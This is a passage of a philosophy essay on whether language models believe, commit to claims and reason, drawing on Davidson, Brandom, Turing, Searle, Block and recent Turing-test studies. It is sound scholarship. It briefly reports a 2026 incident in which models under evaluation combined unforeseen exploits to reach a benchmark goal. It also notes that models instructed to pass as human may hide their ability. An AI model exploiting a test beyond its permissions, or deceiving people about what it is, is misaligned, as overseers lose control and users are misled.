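4. A creature can grasp this only by communicating with other speakers and interpreting what they say.
5. So only a creature that interprets speech has beliefs, desires, fears or intentions.

Davidson supported premise 2 by considering surprise. A man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. If he is surprised, and not merely startled, he realises that his belief was false, and this realisation is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that any creature with an ordinary stock of beliefs must be capable of such surprise.

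Davidson admitted that he did not know how to prove premise 4, so he offered an analogy. A man bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. A surveyor finds the distance by taking bearings from two points, and Davidson thought that two speakers do something similar. Suppose a girl and her father both react to a bird, and to each other's reactions. Her word "cormorant" is then about the bird, which affects them both, rather than the light reaching her eyes. If her father says "heron", she has a reason to think that one of them is wrong.

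But a surveyor can triangulate alone by walking from one point to another, and a solitary creature might likewise compare what it expected to find under a stone with what it finds there. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, concludes that this sort of triangulation gives "minimal help" with the problem Davidson wanted it to solve. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, adds that two creatures could attend to the same object without speaking. She also objects that the girl cannot learn from her father that there is a world outside her unless she already takes him to be part of it.

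### Testing the premises on infants and apes

Roskies points out that "the concept of belief" can have a more or less demanding meaning, and that the meaning determines which premise the evidence counts against. If the concept includes understanding that other people can be mistaken, children usually pass the standard tests of it at about four. But a child of two or three can say "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that she has beliefs, so premise 2 would be false. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that infants of 15 months looked longer when a person searched for a toy somewhere other than where she falsely believed it to be. If infants that young understand false beliefs, premise 4 is false instead, since they can say very little. Later attempts to repeat such results have had mixed success, but Davidson's argument fails whether or not infants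 understand false beliefs.

Suppose instead that a creature needs only to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. The psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys react similarly. Roskies takes these reactions as surprise, and therefore as evidence against premise 4.

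Davidson could reply that the infants' longer looks show something less than surprise. A self-service till will stop if a bag of rice that should weigh a kilogram weighs 600 grams. The till detects a mismatch but has no concept of being wrong, and the same may be true of the infants. The problem with this reply is that the more surprise requires, the less reason there is to think that every creature with beliefs can be surprised.

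Roskies also considers an intermediate meaning, on which a creature must treat others as having mental states that represent the world. She cites a 2000 study by Brian Hare and colleagues, who found that low-ranking chimpanzees went for food when a dominant one could not see it. That suggests some grasp of what another animal sees, but not of what it believes. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported stronger evidence. Apes watching a film tended to look first towards the place where a man wrongly believed something was hidden.

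Roskies concludes that Davidson's argument seems convincing only if a reader takes "the concept of belief" in a weak sense in premise 2 and a strong sense later. Davidson does not fix this serious fault. Some of his readers think he meant only that nobody could confirm a creature's beliefs without talking to it. That view is easier to defend, but it allows that Malcolm's dog may have many kinds of beliefs.

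### The space of reasons and the parrot that says "red"

In "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars argued that when people credit someone with knowledge, they are placing that person's state in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say. They are not describing an inner state.

Sellars told a story about John, who sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lights. John tells a friend that a tie is green. The friend takes it outside, where they see that it is blue. In time John learns to say, indoors, that the tie "looks green". His eyes respond to the tie as before, but he now knows in what light people can trust a report of colour. For Sellars, John knows by looking that a tie is green only if he could give this kind of reason for relying on his eyes.

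Robert Brandom developed the idea in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and later books. He imagines a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. Unlike the Stoics' parrot, which might say "It is day" at midnight, this one is always right. Iron also responds reliably to damp, by rusting, but nobody thinks it has classified the air as damp. Brandom says the parrot does not grasp what follows from its words. It does not treat "That's red" as a reason to say "That's coloured", or as ruling out "That's green". A child who says the traffic light is red and tells her father to stop is drawing a consequence from her words, which the parrot cannot do.

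On Brandom's account, a person who asserts something undertakes a commitment. Listeners keep track of what else the speaker is committed to and whether the speaker is entitled to it. Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

Suppose Ana picks a yellow mushroom and tells Ben, "This is a chanterelle." Her claim also commits her to its being edible. She has a good but inconclusive reason to expect more nearby. She cannot also be entitled to call it a jack-o'-lantern, a similar-looking poisonous mushroom. Ben may repeat her claim and refer anyone who doubts it to her.

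Ana does not have to prove her claim at once. If every reason needed a further reason before anyone could rely on it, nobody could begin, so Brandom lets speakers have entitlement by default until someone gives grounds for doubt. The conversation might go on like this:

| What happens | Ana's commitments | Her entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says that it is a chanterelle | It is a chanterelle, and edible | She has it by default |
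| Ben objects that it seems to have sharp gills, as a jack-o'-lantern does | The same | In doubt until she answers |
| Ana replies that they are blunt ridges | She adds that the ridges are blunt | Restored, if her reply is good |
| Ben cuts the mushroom open and shows her true gills | The same, until she withdraws them | Lost |

Ana and Ben each keep their own score. Ben thinks the mushroom is a jack-o'-lantern, so he can report that Ana called a poisonous mushroom edible. Ana would not describe her claim that way, but if Ben is right, that is what she has to answer for. For Brandom, neither score settles whether the mushroom is edible, because it could still poison them even if Ben agreed with Ana.

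One argument that reasoning needs a second person comes from Saul Kripke's reading of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. If a calculator has only ever added numbers below 57, its answers all fit addition, but they also fit a rule that gives the usual sum for numbers below 57 and 5 for everything else. If it now gives 5 for 57 + 68, its past answers do not show that this is a mistake. People call it broken because they use it to add and judge it by that standard. This is a good reason to think that an individual's past answers alone cannot determine what is correct. But a whole community's past answers are also finite and fit both rules. Other people can correct a speaker, but it is not clear that they can supply the standard either.

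### Whether a language model can undertake a commitment

A language model can do much that Brandom's parrot cannot. If a user types that a mushroom is a chanterelle, the model can list what follows and what would count against it. If the user then mentions sharp gills, the model can generate a defence or a retraction. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts that such replies play a part in conversation but denies that the model asserts anything. The argument is roughly this:

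1. To undertake a commitment, a speaker must have a position in a practice whose members can challenge one another, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements.
2. When people use language models, only people decide what counts as correct, only people answer for the output, and the output has standing only if people take it up.
3. So a model has no such position.
4. So a model undertakes no commitments.

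Fenoglio holds that a more capable model would make no difference, because "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion." Similarly, if a girl signs a loan agreement the day before she comes of age, it may not bind her, but the same signature a day later would. On this view, a model that generates a false statement has not made a mistake of its own, because it never committed itself to the statement's truth.

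Part of premise 2 does not distinguish models from people. If nobody reads a man's letter, nobody can hold him to what he wrote either. And if a user types that 51 is prime, a model may reply that 51 is 3 × 17. Fenoglio could say that this counts as a correction only if the user accepts it, but the same reasoning would apply to a correction from a colleague.

The part about who answers for the output is more convincing. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal heard the case of a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. Fenoglio discusses an incident from July 2026 in which models under evaluation at OpenAI combined unforeseen exploits to reach a benchmark goal. Responsibility for the breach fell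 to people, who had set the goal and the permissions.

Yet an airline must also answer for what its desk clerks tell passengers, and nobody concludes that the clerks assert nothing. Fenoglio needs a further difference, which is that the clerk can lose her own standing, since colleagues may stop trusting her and her manager may reprimand her.

### An inferentialist reply

Philosophers call Brandom's view inferentialism, because it explains what a claim means by what supports it and what follows from it. An inferentialist could use it to argue for the opposite conclusion:

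1. A speaker undertakes a commitment by doing something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute that commitment.
2. It is appropriate to attribute a commitment to anything that draws the consequences of its claim, defends it against objections and withdraws it when the defence fails.
3. Some language models do this within a conversation.
4. So some language models undertake commitments within a conversation.

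Premise 1 is close to what Brandom says. His theory also makes it hard to exclude models merely because they lack senses. A woman blind from birth can mean red by "red". She cannot pick out red things by looking, as the parrot can, but unlike the parrot she knows that ripe tomatoes are usually red and that nothing is red and green all over.

Fenoglio would object to premise 2 because it omits sanctions. But Brandom does not think a sanction has to hurt. He imagines a community in which people may enter a certain hut only if they show a certain leaf. The others might beat an offender with sticks, or bar him from a festival, which changes only what he is permitted to do. In the same way, if pharmacists found that a model often got doses wrong, their hospital could forbid staff to rely on it. The hospital would do the same with a faulty thermometer, but staff can first ask the model to defend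 its answer, which they cannot do with a thermometer.

A more serious problem for the inferentialist is that a model's commitments may not last. If Ana calls the mushroom a chanterelle today, Ben can hold her to it next week. A user who opens a new conversation may get the opposite answer from the same model, and if the system kept no record of the first answer, it has nothing to withdraw. The same network can also defend a claim to one user while attacking it to another. The inferentialist would have to say that the commitments belong to the conversation and not to the network, so the speaker would last only as long as the conversation. Developers can reduce this problem by giving a system lasting memory, whereas Fenoglio's objection is supposed to hold for any model, however it is built.

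In *The Word Made Lifeless*, Brewer (2025) argues that models also lack anything of their own to say. In his example, someone talking to a friend who is going through a divorce rejects one word because it is a cliché and another because it makes the truth sound prettier than it is. Models, he says, choose the words that people would most probably use, which only occasionally match the words that an ideal such as truth requires. That is less accurate for models whose developers also rewarded correct answers, since this training makes true answers more probable. But the developers chose that reward, while the speaker in Brewer's example cares about getting the words right. Giannakidou and Mari, who deny that ChatGPT can judge, also expect something like this care from a speaker. Brandom's account does not require it, so Ana is committed to what she said about the mushroom even if she did not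 care whether it was true.

Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing they now lack. Suppose a parliament let models own money and made them pay damages for false statements. Their answers might not change. If reason consists in having this standing, the models would begin to reason on the day the law took effect, which is hard to believe. A limited company can already make promises and pay for breaking them, and few people think that it reasons apart from its staff. Brandom could reply that he means the standing people give one another in ordinary conversation, not legal standing. But many users already challenge models and hold them to their earlier answers, so this reply makes it harder to deny models that standing.

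### What a conversation leaves out

Sellars distinguished moves into language, moves within it, and moves out of it. Someone who sees a tie and reports its colour makes a move into language, and someone who says "I'll buy it" and then does makes a move out of it. Brandom's parrot can make only moves into language, while a model that has only received and produced text can make only moves within it. Davidson argued that a judge who sees only text cannot tell what a machine's words are about, or whether they are about anything to the machine.

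In "Turing's Test" (1990), collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson drops the contest between machine and person in Turing's imitation game, partly because it rewards tricks. Even a pebble that gave no answers would score something, since a judge might take it for an unusually truculent person. He asks instead what the judge could learn from the machine's replies alone. The judge could see that they were grammatical, fitted together and showed knowledge of the world. Some thought must lie behind them, but it might be a programmer's. The programmer could have known what the words stood for and given the machine only connections between words. Davidson says that the test fails "because it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed".

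Davidson proposes bringing the machine into the open, where the judge can watch how it uses "dog" as dogs come and go. The judge also needs to know how the machine learned the word, because someone might simply have built it to display "That's a dog" whenever its sensors detected one. Davidson does not think a person has to be made of flesh. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he says, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still consider his friend a person.

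Davidson also thought that a machine could not have one belief without a great many others. A computer could report that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, he argued, but it did not know this, because it did not know what a flight was or that Tuesday was a day. This objection is much weaker against current models, which can explain both at length. His objection about the connection between words and things still applies to a model trained only on text. A woman who has never seen a wombat can talk about wombats because she has seen fur, burrows and other animals. The people who wrote the model's training text had seen such things, but the model has not. If developers gave it a camera and a robot arm, an observer could gather the evidence Davidson wanted by watching it learn and use words over a long period.

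Davidson accepted a strange consequence of his demand for a history. He imagined that lightning strikes a rotten log in a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson denied that it would have thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its words seemed to be about. Anyone who finds this incredible can drop the demand for a history and still keep his objection to Turing. If a friend asked the copy for the salt and it passed the salt, the friend would have some evidence of what it took "salt" to mean. Someone who had only exchanged typed messages with it would not have that evidence.

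## Whether a machine that converses also reasons

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, lets the judge see only typed messages, whereas Davidson wanted the judge to see more. In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman who are in another room and tries to work out from their written answers which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to mislead and, if asked about his hair, may write that it is shingled and nine inches long. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before.

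### What Turing claimed for the game

Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to discuss, with the question of whether a machine could do well in the imitation game. He did not define thinking as success in the game. He granted that a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose, and replied only that this objection would not matter if a machine won.

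He defended the game in his reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions that it felt. Turing answered that anyone who insists on this cannot be sure that other people think either. People get round the difficulty with a "polite convention" that everyone does. He also imagined questioning a machine about its sonnet. It might answer that "a spring day" would not scan, and that "a winter's day" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up. His reasoning was roughly this:

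1. People credit one another with thought because of what others say and do.
2. A machine that wins the game provides the same kind of evidence.
3. So people who credit one another with thought should credit the machine too.

Cordemoy relied on other people's bodily resemblance to himself as well as on their conversation, but Premise 1 leaves out the resemblance. A machine lacks it, so the same conversation is weaker evidence of thought in a machine than in a neighbour, though it is still some evidence.

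Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Some organisers of later contests treated this forecast as a pass mark, although he had not set one.

### Recent results

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes games that Jones and Bergen first reported in 2025. The 284 participants, who were students and paid online workers, took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Some models received only brief instructions to pass as human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a chatbot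 from the 1960s that follows simple rules. They later ran 15-minute games with 205 more online workers.

| Machine | Persona | Time | Interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | No | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 5 minutes | 21% |
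| GPT-5 | Yes | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 | Yes | 15 minutes | 56% |
| ELIZA | No | 15 minutes | 17% |

An interrogator who guessed would choose the machine as the human half the time. These interrogators did more than guess, since they usually spotted ELIZA, but they seldom tested anyone's reasoning. In the five-minute games, they made small talk 61% of the time and asked about knowledge or reasoning 12% of the time. Not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human, so a machine that reasons well may have to hide its ability. Turing foresaw this. In his sample dialogue, the witness takes 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gives a total that is 100 too low. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

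*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result with an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, and no time limit. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. In Turing's original game, played with a man and a woman, interrogators were right in only 16 of 37, so the machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison. The paper suggests that short time limits may explain why other models passed, but game length had no significant effect on accuracy in its own data. GPT-4o also failed in five-minute games when it had no persona. The choice of model and its instructions seem a more likely explanation.

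A test in Finnish supports this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people question ChatGPT 5.2 and another person in games lasting 30 to 100 minutes. The judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Bergen had doubted that models could work out for themselves how to seem human, but here the researchers had the model write its own instructions from a description of the experiment. Judges did worst when they relied on writing style, often because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the two apart, but they show that a machine can go undetected in a long conversation.

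### The Chinese room

Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Anything that passes the Turing test can think.
2. Current language models pass it.
3. Current language models are "stochastic parrots" that do not think.

Anyone who accepts the recent results has to give up the first claim or the third. The American philosopher John Searle had already attacked the first. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and an English rulebook for matching them by shape. People outside pass in questions. He follows the rules and passes out answers so good that Chinese speakers take them for a native speaker's. His argument is:

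1. In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

He concludes in *Minds, brains, and programs* that "no program by itself is sufficient for thinking".

The best-known objection to Searle's argument is the systems reply, the first of six in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*. It holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't, just as a person understands English though no single brain cell does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

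Searle's answer to the systems reply assumes that the man would know about any understanding that his memorised rules produced. But when someone asks him in Chinese about a story, the rules produce a sensible answer that he cannot read. What he says in English is a poor guide to what the rules can do, so his sincere "I don't understand Chinese" does not settle whether the system understands it. The systems reply shows a gap in Searle's argument, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

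Searle's rulebook can contain any program, so his argument applies to a language model as much as to the programs of 1980. He could run a language model with pencil and paper, but it would be very slow. At one operation a second, a model that used 10¹² adjustable numbers for each token, with about two operations for each number, would take him more than 60,000 years per token. Readers who feel sure that nothing in the room could understand are probably picturing a man with a few slips of paper, and that is a reason to trust the feeling less.

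Searle's Chinese room argument also concerns understanding, and mostly does not address inference. A man who follows rules for manipulating unfamiliar numerals can multiply them correctly without knowing that they are numerals. Leibniz would have called this blind thought. If such calculation counts as inference, the argument does not show that a machine cannot infer.

### Block's lookup machine

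In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing test by looking up its replies. Its programmers store every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. After each remark from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It would converse as well as its programmers, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal process that produces it.

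An obvious objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. Block answered that it only had to be conceivable, since he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to converse sensibly. Both points are right, because sensible conversation can be good evidence of intelligence without being the same thing. In the same way, a shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order without anyone having sorted it, but a player who picks up a pack in that order has every reason to think that someone did.

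Unlike Block's machine, a language model computes its replies, but his principle still applies. If two things could hold the same conversation yet differ in intelligence, someone who wants to know whether a model reasons has to ask how it gets from the question to the answer.

### Whether a model thinks badly or not at all

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argued in 2024 that ChatGPT does not think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, give their argument as follows:

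1. If language models think, they are rational.
2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. So language models do not think.

The premises can both be true, but only if models do not think, because otherwise a model would be both rational and not rational. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct. An inference is correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with.

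They defend premise 2 by asking what a model's beliefs would be about. They argue that a model has learned which words go together, so if it concluded that bananas are yellow because "yellow" often follows "bananas are", it would be confusing facts about words with facts about fruit. This overlooks that what people write is evidence of how things are. A child who has never seen a banana can learn its colour from a book. The evidence is imperfect, and Rapaport quotes a warning that "pigs fly" may be a more common phrase than "pigs walk". But current models do not generally tell people that pigs fly, so they cannot be relying on the frequency of a phrase alone.

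Gottlieb and colleagues instead attack premise 1, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference, and that to infer is to think. A mathematics teacher who marks a pupil's inference wrong still accepts that the pupil made one. Stoljar and Zhang had a more extreme case in mind, a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that this is not a thinker, which seems reasonable. A coin tossed to answer every question, for example, does not reason at all. But if premise 1 is true only because total failure rules out thinking, premise 2 has to be that models fail totally, not just that they are usually wrong.

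### Association and reasons

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate, as a person does when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. To tell association from reasoning, they ask what can undo each. In an example they take from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, a man vomits after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and from then on the smell makes him feel sick. Learning that someone had poisoned that one plate does not cure him. Smelling lutefisk many times without falling ill might, a process psychologists call extinction. Pairing the smell with something pleasant, which they call counterconditioning, might also work. By contrast, a person gives up an inference on hearing a good reason against it.

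Their argument runs:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental transition, and reasons cannot, it is probably associative.
2. This is true of all the mental transitions in a language model.
3. So those transitions are probably associative.

The discussion of premise 2 covers the ways people change what a model does. If a model always writes "furiously" after "sleep", developers can train it on ordinary text until the habit fades, which resembles extinction. If it calls users' questions stupid, they can give those replies low ratings, which resembles counterconditioning. They can also adjust how randomly the model chooses tokens, but that does not target any particular transition between tokens.

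Conversation is the hard case for Gottlieb and colleagues, because a user who tells a model that Baltimore is not in Texas seems to give it a reason. They argue that the remark cannot be the model's reason for anything, since a reason can move only someone who believes it. In their view, a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and these stay fixed during a conversation. They admit that a model can pick up a new rule from a prompt. For example, a model told that 1 gives 3, 2 gives 5 and 3 gives 7 can answer that 4 gives 9. They concede that this does not look much like association.

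People with severe amnesia are a problem for this reply. Suppose a woman who can form no lasting memories hears that the bridge is down and decides to take the ferry. An hour later she has forgotten why, but she took the ferry for a reason. She held the belief while she needed it, without storing it permanently. Similarly, a model has access to the text of a conversation while the conversation lasts, and that text affects everything the model goes on to write. Gottlieb and colleagues would need a separate argument that a belief has to be stored in the permanent part of a system. Without one, premise 2 is unproved, and the ability to learn a rule from a prompt counts against it.

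### The argument from statistical form

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function κ(*y* | *x*) that gives the probability of the next token *y* based only on the present text *x*, which is limited in length. Højer observes that nothing in the model's training enforces logic.

Højer suggests two ways to measure how closely a model follows logic. If someone rewords a problem without changing its logic, the model's probabilities should hardly change. And if *y* follows from *x* by a rule of logic, the model should give *y* a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Models may come close on both measures because their training text mostly follows logic, but nothing guarantees that they will. Højer takes reasoning to mean thinking logically and systematically, and he therefore denies that models reason. He would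 say that they perform inference in the statistical sense, going from a sample to a prediction.

The form he describes fits too many things to support this argument. A pocket calculator's next state also depends only on its present state and the next key, yet it follows the rules of arithmetic. If a person's next word depends on the present state of their brain and surroundings, people have this form too. Rapaport similarly remarks that human brains, at bottom, fire neurons. People also commit fallacies, so the missing guarantee does not distinguish models from people either.

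Højer's measures are more useful than his conclusion, because they make the dispute about how often a model makes mistakes. If a model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, independently of the other steps, it will complete a 100-step argument correctly about 37% of the time and a 500-step argument less than 1% of the time. A long correct argument is therefore good evidence that the model either makes mistakes very rarely or can catch them.

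### Reasoning as search

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define reasoning as a search for a chain of intermediate ideas that connects a question to its answer. A language model could in principle meet this definition. The reasoner goes from the problem *x* to a first state *s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), then to *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), and so on, and stops at the first state that solves the problem. Each result helps determine what to try next and when to stop. They find the idea in Locke, who said that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it has to search for others to put between them.

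For example, someone who wants to factor 2,021 may notice that it is 4 less than 2,025, which is the square of 45. She remembers that a difference of two squares factors, tries 45 − 2 and 45 + 2, finds that 43 × 47 = 2,021, and stops. With another number, she would have taken different steps, and perhaps many more.

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish reasoning from two easier ways to get a right answer. The first is memorisation, as when a person can name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof simply because they have learned the name. They call the second "comprehension", though it involves little more than association. In one test question, Sammy wanted to go where the people were, and the correct choice, "populated areas", is the one whose words fit best. They also note that a type of problem that may need real search the fourth time a solver meets it may need none by the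 ten-thousand-and-first. They therefore want researchers to check both whether a model's steps are valid and whether those steps produced its answer. Experiments on chains of thought have shown that these are separate matters.

The definition is a little too broad, because it also covers a program that finds its way out of a maze by choosing its moves based on what it has found so far. To count as inference in the usual sense, the steps must also support one another. Nwadike and colleagues mostly fill this gap by requiring that the steps be valid.

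### Two proofs

Mathematical proofs are a good test of these accounts, because each line has to follow from earlier ones and a computer can check that it does. One recent proof concerns operators, which are rules that take each vector in a space to a vector in the same space while preserving addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator never moves a vector out of it. The axis of a turning globe is invariant, because every point on the axis stays on it. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the whole space and the zero vector alone.

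*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic settled the problem in the negative on 2 December 2026 with a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. The paper constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. According to the report, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers verified a formal version.

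The second case is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The school method takes about *n*³ operations, and decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes an AI-generated proof, which OpenAI released on 24 November, that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, this would take about 10⁹ operations instead of the school method's 10¹². Maier reports that OpenAI had published the faster method in October and that outside researchers have since re-proved it. OpenAI's November paper adds a proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

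Memory cannot explain either result, because nobody had published a proof of either. Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no such subspace on other spaces, but their work was available to every mathematician who had tried the problem. Testing random text with a proof checker could not have found the proofs, because there are too many possible texts.

The matrix result is especially hard to explain by association between familiar phrases. Many researchers expected the exponent to be 2, so a system that followed what people usually write would have tended toward 2. To prove 9/4, the system had to produce steps that led away from the expected answer. If the associations were between mathematical ideas instead of phrases, as Gottlieb and colleagues could say, they would still have to lead from premises to what follows from them often enough to complete a new proof. The man's nausea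 at the smell of lutefisk doesn't do this, since it persists whether or not the fish is safe.

If "association" includes moving from one idea to another because the first supports the second, it includes most of what people used to call inference. The Stoics took inference to be grasping "if this, then that", and Hobbes took it to be working out what follows from names. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, whose theory Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, treats inference as a refined form of association. He counts lionesses as inferring when they learn that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. On his view, the fact that a model associates does not show that it doesn't infer.

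Other theories leave more room for doubt. Paul Boghossian holds that a person who infers must *take* the premises to support the conclusion. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum require only that a rule built into the mind act on the structure of its thoughts, whether or not the mind reflects on the rule. We cannot tell from a correct proof whether a network contains such a rule, still less whether it takes the premises to support the conclusion. Researchers would have to examine the network to find out whether it contains the rule. To find out whether it takes premises to support a conclusion, they would first have to agree on what taking involves, and Boghossian himself denies that it requires a thought about one's own thoughts.

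Højer can also accept both proofs, since his description of the model is still true. But that description was true of models that could not do school arithmetic, so it does not explain what changed. His distinction between statistical inference and reasoning is also harder to apply now. The proof that no method beats 9/4 is a deduction about every possible method, not a prediction from a sample, whatever process produced it.

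### Whether the system or one of its parts infers

Gottlieb and colleagues have another reply, which applies to proofs as well as to playing chess or writing code. They argue that a capacity may involve inference even though the creature that has it does not infer. In sight, for example, a small object nearby and a large one far away can make the same pattern of light on the eye, so the visual system has to infer which is there, while the person just sees the object. In the same way, finding a proof may require inference somewhere inside a model without the model itself inferring anything.

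Critics who give the systems reply to Searle say that the whole system may understand even if the part they can question does not. Gottlieb and colleagues say the reverse about inference, that a part may infer when the whole does not. Either is possible, so a critic of machine reasoning needs some way to tell which inferences belong to the whole.

One sign that a person's inference is reasoning is that reasons can change it. Two lines of equal length look unequal if one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. They still look unequal after a person measures them, so her knowledge does not correct whatever her visual system infers. But if someone shows her a gap in a proof she has written, she can repair the faulty step, or withdraw it and everything that depended on it. Current language models can often do this too. The test suggested by Socrates's account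 of opinion, which uses good and bad objections, could therefore be applied to proofs. If a model passed, its inferences would be more like the ones the person makes in her proof than the ones her visual system makes.

A defender of the reply could attribute the repair to some part of the model as well. But a mathematician's repairs depend on parts of her brain, and nobody concludes from this that she infers nothing. The defender would have to name something that makes the inference hers and that the model lacks, such as awareness of her reasons or a point of view that outlasts the conversation. If the model does lack it, that may be a reason to deny that the model is a thinker, but not to deny that an inference took place.
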